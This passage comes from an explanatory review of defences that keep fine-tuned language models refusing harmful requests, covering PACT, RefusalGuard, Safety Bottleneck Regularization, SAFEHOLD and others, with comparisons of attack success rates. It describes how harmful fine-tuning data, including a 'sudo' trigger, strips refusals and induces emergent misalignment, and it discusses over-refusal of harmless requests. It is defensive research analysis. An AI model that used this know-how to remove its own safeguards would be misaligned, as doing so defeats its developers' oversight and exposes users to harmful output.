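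$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(I_{\text{ft}}-I_{\text{no prompt}})}},$$

where each $I$ is the fraction of the 50 words needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so $c$ always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. PACT applies the full weight only near the start of the answer and reduces it later.

The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, training Qwen2.5-7B on news topics with 10% harmful data:

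| Penalty | Accuracy | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Restricted to 50 safety words | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Weighted by $d(v)$ | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With the no-prompt reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| With less of that reference later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Despite the paper's title, restricting the penalty to a few words lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only 4 points on this test. Using the no-prompt reference lowered it by 41 points, though it might have worked less well without the earlier changes.

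Tests beyond the training data used three public sets of harmful requests, while the harmful training examples came from a fourth. When Qwen was fine-tuned on mathematics, PACT cut its HarmBench ASR from 94.5% to 29.5%, still well above the original 7.0%. In the one comparison with wholly harmless data, on news topics, HarmBench ASR was only 8% with ordinary fine-tuning, so there was almost nothing for PACT to prevent. With PACT, it was 6%.

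### Anchors against emergent misalignment

Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model learns broad bad behaviour from narrow data, as in the earlier example of insecure code. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers about programming, law, medicine and security. They wanted defences that prevented the broad effect but still let the model learn the narrow behaviour. They used the model's ability to learn the narrow behaviour to test whether a defence blocks learning in general.

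Besides a KL penalty, they tested four other kinds of defence:

- LDIFS penalises changes in the model's activations at every fifth layer.
- A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activations under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one. Adding it to the activations during training supplies the bad trait from outside, so the weights have less need to learn it.
- Inoculation prompting has the same aim but uses words. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
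- Interleaving adds harmless instruction examples to the training data.

The researchers also developed a way to choose the interleaved examples. If $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on an answer and $L_{\text{al}}$ is the aligned model's loss, the score is

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}.$$

Examples score highly when an aligned model predicts them well and a misaligned model predicts them badly. An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned model and 1.0 under the aligned model scores about 0.5. Many high-scoring examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers removed them. The misaligned models used for scoring had never seen the dataset under test.

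The table averages the results over the four datasets. The general questions had nothing to do with the training subjects.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Random interleaving, 5% extra data | 2.2% | 35.5% |
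| Selected interleaving, 5% extra data | 1.0% | 36.3% |
| Aligned model's own answers, 5% extra data | 1.9% | 36.6% |

Kaczér and colleagues report a reduction of about 95% from the KL penalty, but their results for the individual datasets average 91.5%. The reduction is 96.6% for the persona vector and 94.3% for selected interleaving.

The KL penalty and the aligned model's own answers are closely related mathematically, but they had different effects on the narrow behaviour. The KL penalty was applied to the training prompts, where it opposed the answers the model was supposed to learn, and it nearly halved the narrow behaviour. The aligned model's own answers were to other prompts, and using them as an anchor left the narrow behaviour intact. The two anchors also differed in strength, but the result suggests that the choice of prompts determines much of how an anchor affects the intended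 learning.

The KL penalty also kept the model from learning to simplify algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean division. The model scored 30% to 38% on the swapped versions after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% to 1% with the penalty, no better than before training. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language that models rarely see in training, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

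The penalty may have caused the algebra result by slowing learning so much that one epoch wasn't enough. Its strength doesn't fully explain the result. At the $\lambda = 0.1$ used in the experiment, a completely new answer could still reach a probability of 91% in the two-word model with the aligned probabilities first. With the order reversed, an answer that started at one in a million could reach about two-thirds.

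Persona vectors failed when the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Without the vector, training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With it, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength, whereas interleaving did not harm accuracy.

Kaczér and colleagues therefore recommend interleaving selected data. The case for it is weaker in the 32-billion-weight model, where selected interleaving reduced broad misalignment by an average of about 87%, compared with about 93% for the KL penalty and 98% for the persona vector. The evidence beyond the anchored prompts is also thin, because the general test has eight questions, each in three formats. Peng and colleagues' result with safe answers to harmful requests separately supports mixing in examples.

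Kaczér and colleagues also describe work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, which found that learning to behave badly in general takes a smaller change in the weights than learning to behave badly on one subject only, and gives a more stable solution. If so, a penalty on distance in weights could make bad behaviour more likely to spread, because it favours smaller changes. A KL penalty can confine the bad behaviour to one subject, but the misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty. A company that fine-tunes a model in several stages would therefore have to apply the penalty throughout.

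### RefusalGuard: keeping edits away from refusal

LDIFS shows that a penalty on activations can have almost no effect. *RefusalGuard* uses a more selective one. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations at chosen layers. Before training, the method finds a few directions in the aligned model's activations that control refusal, and the combinations of these with non-negative amounts form what the paper calls a refusal cone. If the columns of $B$ are these directions, an edit that changes an activation from $h$ to $\tilde h$ costs

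$$\lambda\,\|BB^{\top}(\tilde h - h)\|^2.$$

With two coordinates, the first of which controls refusal, an edit of $(0.3, 0.4)$ costs $0.09\lambda$ and an edit of $(0, 0.4)$ costs nothing.

The method computes the penalty on the fine-tuning inputs. If those are mathematics problems, an edit could avoid the refusal directions on all of them and still move along those directions on a request for malware. Each layer's edits always lie in a few learned directions, which offers some protection. If these become perpendicular to the refusal directions, the edits cannot move along the refusal directions on any prompt. The penalty encourages this but does not guarantee it. It also counts only the edit made at each layer, so it misses any change in refusal that an edit causes in later layers.

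The main experiments used ten harmful training examples and tested the models on three public sets of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B had ASRs of 69% to 75% with ordinary LoRA and 0.9% to 2.0% with RefusalGuard. Gemma-2-9B had ASRs of 68% to 74% with LoRA and 1.3% to 3.0% with RefusalGuard. On school mathematics, the models scored 9 to 10 points lower with RefusalGuard than with LoRA.

RefusalGuard does much less well on another measure in the same results. On the DirectHarm4 requests, Gemma's ASR with RefusalGuard was 2.9%, but 35.5% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest rating for harmfulness. With LoRA the two figures were close, at 67.5% and 65.5%, so by the harmfulness rating RefusalGuard prevented a little under half of the worst answers. Since ASR and the refusal rate add up to 100% throughout the results, RefusalGuard may have preserved the phrases used in refusals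 better than it preserved actual refusal. Answers that begin with an apology and then help would produce this pattern.

### Fixing the last hidden state

Lu and colleagues' Safety Bottleneck Regularization uses separate prompts and anchors the model at the last point before it chooses a word. There the final layer's activation $h$, known as the final hidden state, determines the score of every possible next word $t$:

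$$\text{score}(t) = h^{\top} w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a fixed list of numbers for that word. Earlier layers offer many routes to the same word, but every route has to pass through $h$. The developer stores the aligned model's $h$ at the end of each of $K$ high-risk prompts, such as a question about making a bomb, and adds to the training loss

$$\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{aligned}}(x_k)\|^2.$$

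If this term reaches zero, the model's first-word probabilities on those prompts exactly match the aligned model's. The anchor doesn't directly constrain later words or responses to other prompts.

An experiment that anchored different layers of Llama-3.1-8B supports the idea of a bottleneck. The harmful score was 76.8% with the second of the model's 32 layers anchored and 55.9% with the thirtieth, but 5.8% with the last. Training the two layers above the thirtieth was evidently enough to bypass the anchor.

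With eight anchor prompts and 10% harmful data, the average harmful score over four tasks fell from 70.7% to 5.7%, with no loss of task performance. The test used 1,000 requests that were in neither the training data nor the anchors. A single anchor prompt worked almost as well, cutting the score on the film-review task from 67.8% to about 6%. The protection also held when the attacker taught the model to comply only after the word "sudo". Although no anchor contained that trigger, the harmful score with it was 4.7%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

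The researchers explain this by where the prompts lie in the space of final hidden states. The average squared distance from the bomb question was about 2.5 for 100 other harmful requests and 6.8 for 100 harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were film reviews, which differ from the bomb question in both form and content. Measuring the distance to harmless questions, such as how to make a cake, would show whether the harmful requests are close to the bomb question because they are harmful or just because they are questions.

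According to the conference summary of *Safety Anchor* (ICML 2026), a model with this defence "remains safe no matter how its internal settings are altered", but a later test by another team contradicts this. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, applied the method to five models of 3 to 8 billion weights and tested them on requests for malicious code. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 73.1%, compared with 95.1% without a defence. Their test differed from the original in its subject, its wholly harmful training data and its learning rate, which was 20 times as high. The comparison can't separate the effects of these three changes, but the defence preserved few refusals when they were combined.

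### SAFEHOLD: training the whole refusal

Tian and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful data and measured how likely it was to start with a refusal on 110 harmful requests. The probability was still above 90% for 32 requests, but the model went on to give harmful content for 22 of them. An anchor that perfectly preserves the first word of a response can therefore still fail to prevent a harmful answer. Helping the model recognise harm wouldn't be enough either, because in three fine-tuned models that complied with about 97% or more of harmful requests, simple classifiers could still use the activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

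The SAFEHOLD method uses eight harmful prompts from AdvBench and adds two terms to the training loss. One is a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary for the first word of the answer, with the fine-tuned model's distribution as the first argument of the divergence. The other trains the model to produce a fixed two-sentence refusal in full. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples from general subjects, averaged over the five models and three sets of requests for malicious code.

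| Added to the training loss | ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1% |
| KL anchor on the first word | 71.9% |
| KL anchor, plus training on the refusal's first word | 61.7% |
| Training on the whole refusal | 43.3% |
| KL anchor, plus training on the whole refusal (SAFEHOLD) | 23.1% |

Before any fine-tuning, the same models had an average ASR of 52.0%, so SAFEHOLD made them safer than they were at the start. An anchor to the original model can't do that by itself. Much of the benefit must come from teaching the models new refusal behavior, which the paper understates by using the word "preserve" to describe the method.

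SAFEHOLD only partly restored the fine-tuned models' probability of starting with a refusal. On 48 harmful requests that were not among the eight prompts, this probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 in the aligned models and fell to between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning without the defence. With SAFEHOLD, it was between 0.34 and 0.77, a recovery of 63% to 83% of the loss. For the Qwen model, the probability was 0.86 before fine-tuning, 0.05 after fine-tuning without SAFEHOLD, and 0.59 after fine-tuning with it.

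This is better evidence of transfer than most anchors have, because the training data, the eight prompts and the test requests all came from different collections. But the results are sensitive to the settings. For one DeepSeek model, the average ASR was 34.8% with the recommended weight on the refusal term, 69.7% with half that weight and 59.2% with double. The ablations used one random seed, so some of that variation could be due to chance.

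Tian and colleagues also report that SAFEHOLD refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. By the same measure, the undefended models refused 59% of them while answering 95% of the harmful requests. It is unclear why training on compliant answers would make a model do both, so SAFEHOLD's low refusal rate needs checking with another judge.

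## How to judge whether an anchor has kept a model safe

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but nobody could use it. A developer who deletes all the fine-tuning gets the safe model back, but it hasn't learned anything. So an anchor has worked only if the fine-tuned model meets three conditions:

1. It still refuses harmful requests.
2. It has learned the new task.
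3. It still answers harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous.

### Passing one condition and failing another

Wang, Shi and colleagues compared their PACT method with older defences, including Safe LoRA and AsFT, by training models on mathematics with 10% harmful data. With Safe LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench was 9.0% after training, compared with 9.5% before, but its mathematics score also fell slightly, from 73.4% to 72.9%. Safe LoRA had apparently removed the benefit of the mathematics training along with the harm. AsFT failed on both safety and learning with Gemma-2-9B, which still answered 87% of the harmful requests and improved its mathematics score only from 73.5% to 73.6%.

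Two ratios make such results easier to interpret: the share of the task improvement that remains under the defence, and the share of the rise in ASR that the defence prevents. In the same experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 56.6% to 81.7% and its ASR from 7.0% to 94.5%.

| Defence | Improvement kept | Rise in ASR prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | −2% | 17% |
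| Safe LoRA | 68% | 57% |
| AsFT | 95% | 53% |
| PACT | 97% | 74% |

The first ratio is useful only if the model has something to learn from fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score by only 2.2 points, so this model is a poor test of the second condition.

Researchers often leave out the third condition. XSTest, a public test of excessive caution, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe ones. The main results for PACT and for Safety Bottleneck Regularization, which anchors the final hidden state, cover only harm and accuracy. A method could therefore do well in these comparisons by making the model refuse too much. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, a model trained with Lisa refused about a fifth of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

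### Comparing models of different ability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first train a model to do its task well and only then test how safe it is. They trained each of four models with four LoRA settings, chose the most accurate checkpoint, as a developer would, and tested it on 1,840 harmful requests.

For Safe LoRA they also picked the checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K.

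| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The safest checkpoint kept only 17% of the improvement in mathematics, while the most accurate one kept 97%. Their safety results differed by about 13 answers out of 1,840. Reporting only the safest checkpoint would make Safe LoRA seem to sacrifice far more of the improvement than it needs to.

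Whether Safe LoRA helped also depended on the model. On GSM8K, it made Qwen3-4B both safer and more accurate than ordinary LoRA did. On science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of Qwen3-8B was less accurate than the ordinary LoRA version (75.9% versus 77.7%) and gave more harmful answers (9.7% versus 5.7%).

Measured harmfulness also depends on when the model is tested. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. A researcher who stops after one epoch may therefore measure a less safe model than the one a developer would deploy.

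Comparisons are least reliable when one model has stopped writing coherent answers. Qwen3-4B was one of the models that learned to answer in single letters after ordinary training on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. Llama Guard tends to mark such answers as unsafe. This model had a harmful rate of 48.7%, compared with 5.8% for the most accurate Safe LoRA version. Safe LoRA reduced the incoherence, so the two rates don't show how much of the drop was a real gain in safety.

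Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text, and a high value is a sign that the answers may be meaningless. They also suggest rewriting the safety test in the format of the training task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions would be tested on harmful multiple-choice questions.

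Even with coherent models, the conclusion can depend on the requests and the judge. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than before on requests from SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on requests from BeaverTails. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer answers as harmful after the last epoch than after the first, while a second judge, which checked for compliance, flagged more.

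### When other groups run the same defence

Defences usually look best in the papers that introduce them. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested three older defences on models of 1 to 9 billion weights, using fine-tuning data that was 10% harmful. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) on HarmBench.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
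| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 94.5% | 80.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 95.0% | 45.5% | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0% | 45.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 87.0% | 78.5% | 9.0% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 77.0% | 34.5% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 86.0% | 42.5% | 57.0% | 87.0% |

Each of the three defences beats the other two in at least one comparison in the table. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, AsFT had scored 4.0% on news topics with Llama-2 and 5.2% with Qwen-2-7B.

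In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) gave three models of 4 to 9 billion weights extra safety training, then fine-tuned them on data that was half harmful. AsFT and Safe LoRA kept harm close to its level after the safety training, but the models learned almost no mathematics. The table gives harmful scores, then accuracy, on GSM8K.

| | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
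| Original model | 43.0%, 28.0% | 55.3%, 18.5% |
| After extra safety training | 35.0%, 17.0% | 78.6%, 17.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7%, 63.3% | 89.4%, 35.5% |
| AsFT | 34.8%, 13.8% | 79.6%, 20.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8%, 13.5% | 77.8%, 17.3% |
| Lisa | 53.2%, 29.0% | 84.8%, 42.7% |

So AsFT constrained the model too little in one group's experiments and too much in another's. This may be partly because the groups' training settings allowed the model to move by different amounts. AdamW, the optimiser these papers mostly use, changes each trained number by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough ceiling on how far training can move each number. The table also includes Lu and colleagues' main experiments on constrained fine-tuning.

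| Experiment | Examples (harmful) | Steps | Learning rate | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 (100) | 1,250 | 0.00005 | 0.063 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1,000 (100) | 625 | 0.00001 | 0.006 |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues | 5,000 (500) | 7,500 | 0.00003 | 0.225 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 1,000 (500) | 2,000 | 0.00001 | 0.020 |

By this measure, Wang, Shi and colleagues trained 11 times as hard as Entesari and Fazlyab. Entesari and Fazlyab also set LoRA to shrink each update to an eighth of its size. These differences fit the direction of the disagreement about AsFT but can't fully explain it, because Yang and colleagues also ran AsFT on 2,500 examples, where the product reaches 0.156, and the harmful score was still 4.0%.

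The judge and the harmful data are less likely explanations. Yang and colleagues rechecked their results with Llama Guard 3, the judge that Wang, Shi and colleagues used, and got similar scores. They also tried AdvBench, the source of the harmful examples in the PACT tests, and AsFT scored 1.6%. The remaining possible explanations are the models, the test requests and the code. An error in the code is a real possibility for Llama-3.1-8B, because AsFT did worse than no defence on that model (97.8% compared with 81.5% on a second test, StrongREJECT), and even a penalty with no effect should match ordinary fine-tuning.

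Safe LoRA's scores in the PACT tests suggest that its threshold fit badly, although Yang and colleagues had tuned it. On film reviews and news topics, its ASR was the same as that of ordinary fine-tuning, as we would expect if the method had edited hardly any updates. On Llama-3.1-8B, safety and accuracy both returned to about their starting values, which is consistent with editing nearly all of the updates.

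Results for constrained fine-tuning varied just as much. Lu and colleagues used this defence when training Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and got a harmful score of 20.7% and an accuracy of 88.0%. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained about 36 times as hard, by the measure above, and got an ASR of 78.5% and an accuracy of 77.6%. Lu and colleagues also report that existing defences exceeded a harmful score of 30% within the first ten epochs of 50-epoch runs. That can't be true of constrained fine-tuning, because its harmful score was still 25.9% after twenty epochs in their main results for the same task.

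The choice of test requests can affect the measured safety of a model more than the choice of defence. After constrained fine-tuning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.0% of the HarmBench requests but only 10.9% of those in StrongREJECT. AsFT and PACT tied at 9.3% on StrongREJECT, but PACT's rate on HarmBench was 18.5 points lower than AsFT's.

### A defence that made harmless training dangerous

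All these comparisons mixed harmful examples into the training data. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested defences with entirely harmless training data. The model's ASR was 4.5% before fine-tuning.

| Training | Medical data | Financial data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| Safety-aware probing | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
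| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| The paper's own method | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Vaccine, a 2024 defence, disturbs the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside it) so that the model learns to withstand it. It chooses the disturbance by following the gradient of the training loss. According to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, this pushes the model towards harmful behaviour when the data contain no harmful examples.

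The result may not show how well Vaccine works when used as its designers intended, because the researchers seem, from the workshop paper's explanation, to have run it on the medical data itself. Entesari and Fazlyab used it during safety training, before the user's data arrived. Vaccine gave mixed results at that earlier stage. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average harmful score from 70.7% to 62.5%. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests on film reviews, it lowered the score for Llama-3.1-8B from 91.0% to 85.1% but raised it for Qwen-3.5-4B from 54.6% to 68.8%.

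Safety-aware probing failed for a different reason. It uses a probe, trained on harmful examples, to decide which way to disturb the model. Harmless data never activate the probe, so the direction becomes arbitrary. The scores fit this explanation only loosely, since the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on medical data and slightly better on financial data.

The paper's own method also uses a disturbance, but with a different target. At each step it searches, within a size limit, for the disturbance that moves the model's outputs furthest from those of a frozen aligned copy, measured by KL divergence, and trains the model to withstand it. This gives the search a safety signal even when the data contain none. A second part, RepAnchor, penalises changes in the activations of the layers that drift most.

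With both parts, the ASR was 2.5% after training on code, and the model solved 78% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 72% after ordinary fine-tuning. All the ASRs are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that the test used 200 requests. If so, the differences from the original 4.5% are only a few answers. The gap from ordinary fine-tuning on financial data, however, is far too large to be chance.

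The researchers also compared the activations of the fine-tuned and aligned models using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The average stayed above 0.988 even as safety collapsed, mostly within the first 50 to 250 steps. They conclude that the fault lies more in the outputs than in the internal representations. If so, the KL part probably contributes more to safety than RepAnchor does, but the headline scores are for both together.

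### What an average can hide

Suppose an aligned model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts with probability 0.99. After fine-tuning, 95 prompts are unchanged, but on the other five the probability of refusing has fallen to 0.01. The loss on each of those five has risen by $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$, so the average rise is

$$\frac{95 \times 0 + 5 \times 4.6}{100} = 0.23.$$

This model would pass a limit of 0.25 on the average, even if all five prompts asked for malware. So would a model whose loss had risen by 0.23 on every prompt, which refuses each one with probability 0.79. The average can't distinguish the two models, but if both sample their answers from these probabilities, the first complies with about 6 of the 100 prompts and the second with about 21.

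Entesari and Fazlyab replace the average with a chance constraint. Let $\Delta_i$ be the rise in loss on safety example $i$. At most a share $\alpha$ of the examples may have a rise above $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha.$$

This count jumps from one whole number to the next, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The researchers therefore replace each example's 0 or 1 with a ramp, $\max(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\,0)$, that is never smaller than the value it replaces. If the average of the ramps is at most $\alpha$, the original condition must hold.

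Their main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 10$. With those values the ramp simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$, and the constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\Delta_i, 0) \le 0.005.$$

This is also a limit on an average, though the paper doesn't mention it. Unlike an ordinary average, it doesn't let improvement on one prompt make up for damage on another, and it is very strict. The model with five lost prompts exceeds the limit 46 times over, although the chance constraint taken literally would accept it because exactly 5% of its prompts have failed. The better protection in this example comes from the strict ramp, not from counting failures.

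To enforce the limit, the method checks each training step before taking it. With $g$ for the average of the ramps minus $\alpha$, the step direction is

$$d = -\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \mu\,\nabla g, \qquad \mu = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g\cdot\nabla L_{\text{task}}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right).$$

Suppose the task pulls two weights in the direction $(1, 1)$, $\nabla g$ is $(0, 2)$ and the model is exactly at the limit, so $g = 0$. Then $\mu = 0.5$ and the step becomes $(1, 0)$, which keeps all the movement that doesn't affect safety. When the model is inside the limit, the method permits some movement towards it. The researchers set $\kappa$ to one divided by the learning rate so that, to a first approximation, a single step can reach the limit but not cross it. Because the method recomputes $\nabla g$ at every step, it can follow sensitive directions that change during training.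 It can still overshoot the limit because it estimates everything from small batches.

On GSM8K, this method kept Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful score at 36.0% and gave an accuracy of 26.7%. That accuracy is better than AsFT's 13.8%, but far below the 63.3% of ordinary fine-tuning and no better than the original model's 28.0%. The method also didn't improve the worst cases here. For the prompt at the 90th percentile of harmfulness, the judge's estimated probability of harm was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for AsFT.

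The Llama-3.1-8B results have a more basic problem, which is that the extra safety training raised the model's harmful score from 55.3% to 78.6%. The method then kept the score near that level during fine-tuning, at 79.4%, which counts as a success by the paper's standard because fine-tuning did almost no further damage. But an anchor can't make a model safer than its reference, so researchers should report how safe the reference is and compare it with the original model.

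### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model more than once. If each round is allowed to lose 5% of the refusals left after the previous one, the model could keep only 81% of them after four rounds and 60% after ten. Comparing every round with the original aligned model reveals this gradual loss.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion weights on four harmless datasets in a row: Dolly, GSM8K, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, averaged over the four rounds.

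| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The first two models had started at 2.1% and 3.2%. The KL penalty barely helped, although it tied each model's outputs to the aligned model's. O-LoRA, which learns each task in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks, did much better. (Bach and colleagues write that EWC made Llama less safe, but on this test it made the model slightly safer. On HarmBench, EWC's ASR was 31.0%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.)

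The last row is their own method, which discards examples with extreme losses and trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradient norms are closest to the median. The examples with the largest gradients had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, so the method mostly avoids training a model that gives long answers to give very short ones. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still, with ASRs of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

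The averages don't show whether damage builds up from round to round or comes mainly from one dataset. The order of the datasets did matter. With randomly chosen examples, Llama's ASR was 31.9% in the original order, 7.8% when medical questions came before mathematics, and 15.5% when mathematics came last. A defence tested on one sequence could look several times better or worse on another.

Repeated training also makes the second condition harder to meet, because the model has to keep the skills it learned earlier. Under ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 76.6% on GSM8K just after learning it and 40.4% two rounds later. With the middling gradients, it started lower, at 69.9%, but fell only to 61.8%.

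### Who runs the training

An anchor protects a model only if the person running the training uses it. On a fine-tuning service, customers upload data, and the company trains the model and keeps the weights. The company can apply an anchor to every job, keep its safety prompts from customers, and test all three conditions before releasing the model. It can also screen the data, but screening alone isn't enough because harmful data such as the "obedient agent" examples can pass.

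These methods would also make the company's training take longer. Safety Bottleneck Regularization with eight anchor prompts made training take 1.07 times as long in Lu and colleagues' tests. Bach and colleagues measured 1.42 times for their KL penalty and 1.5 times for choosing examples by gradient. The chance constraint roughly doubles the time for each step.

The anchor is part of the training procedure, and nothing in the published weights enforces it, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it without the anchor. For open models, these methods can therefore keep developers from removing refusals by accident, but they can't stop anyone who wants to remove them.

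Defences such as Vaccine and Booster address that harder problem by changing the model before its release, so that the protection is built into the weights. They gave little protection in Entesari and Fazlyab's tests with half the data harmful. On film reviews, Booster lowered Llama-3.1-8B's harmful score only from 91.0% to 89.4%, and Qwen-3.5-4B scored 66.5% with Booster, compared with 54.6% with only ordinary safety training.
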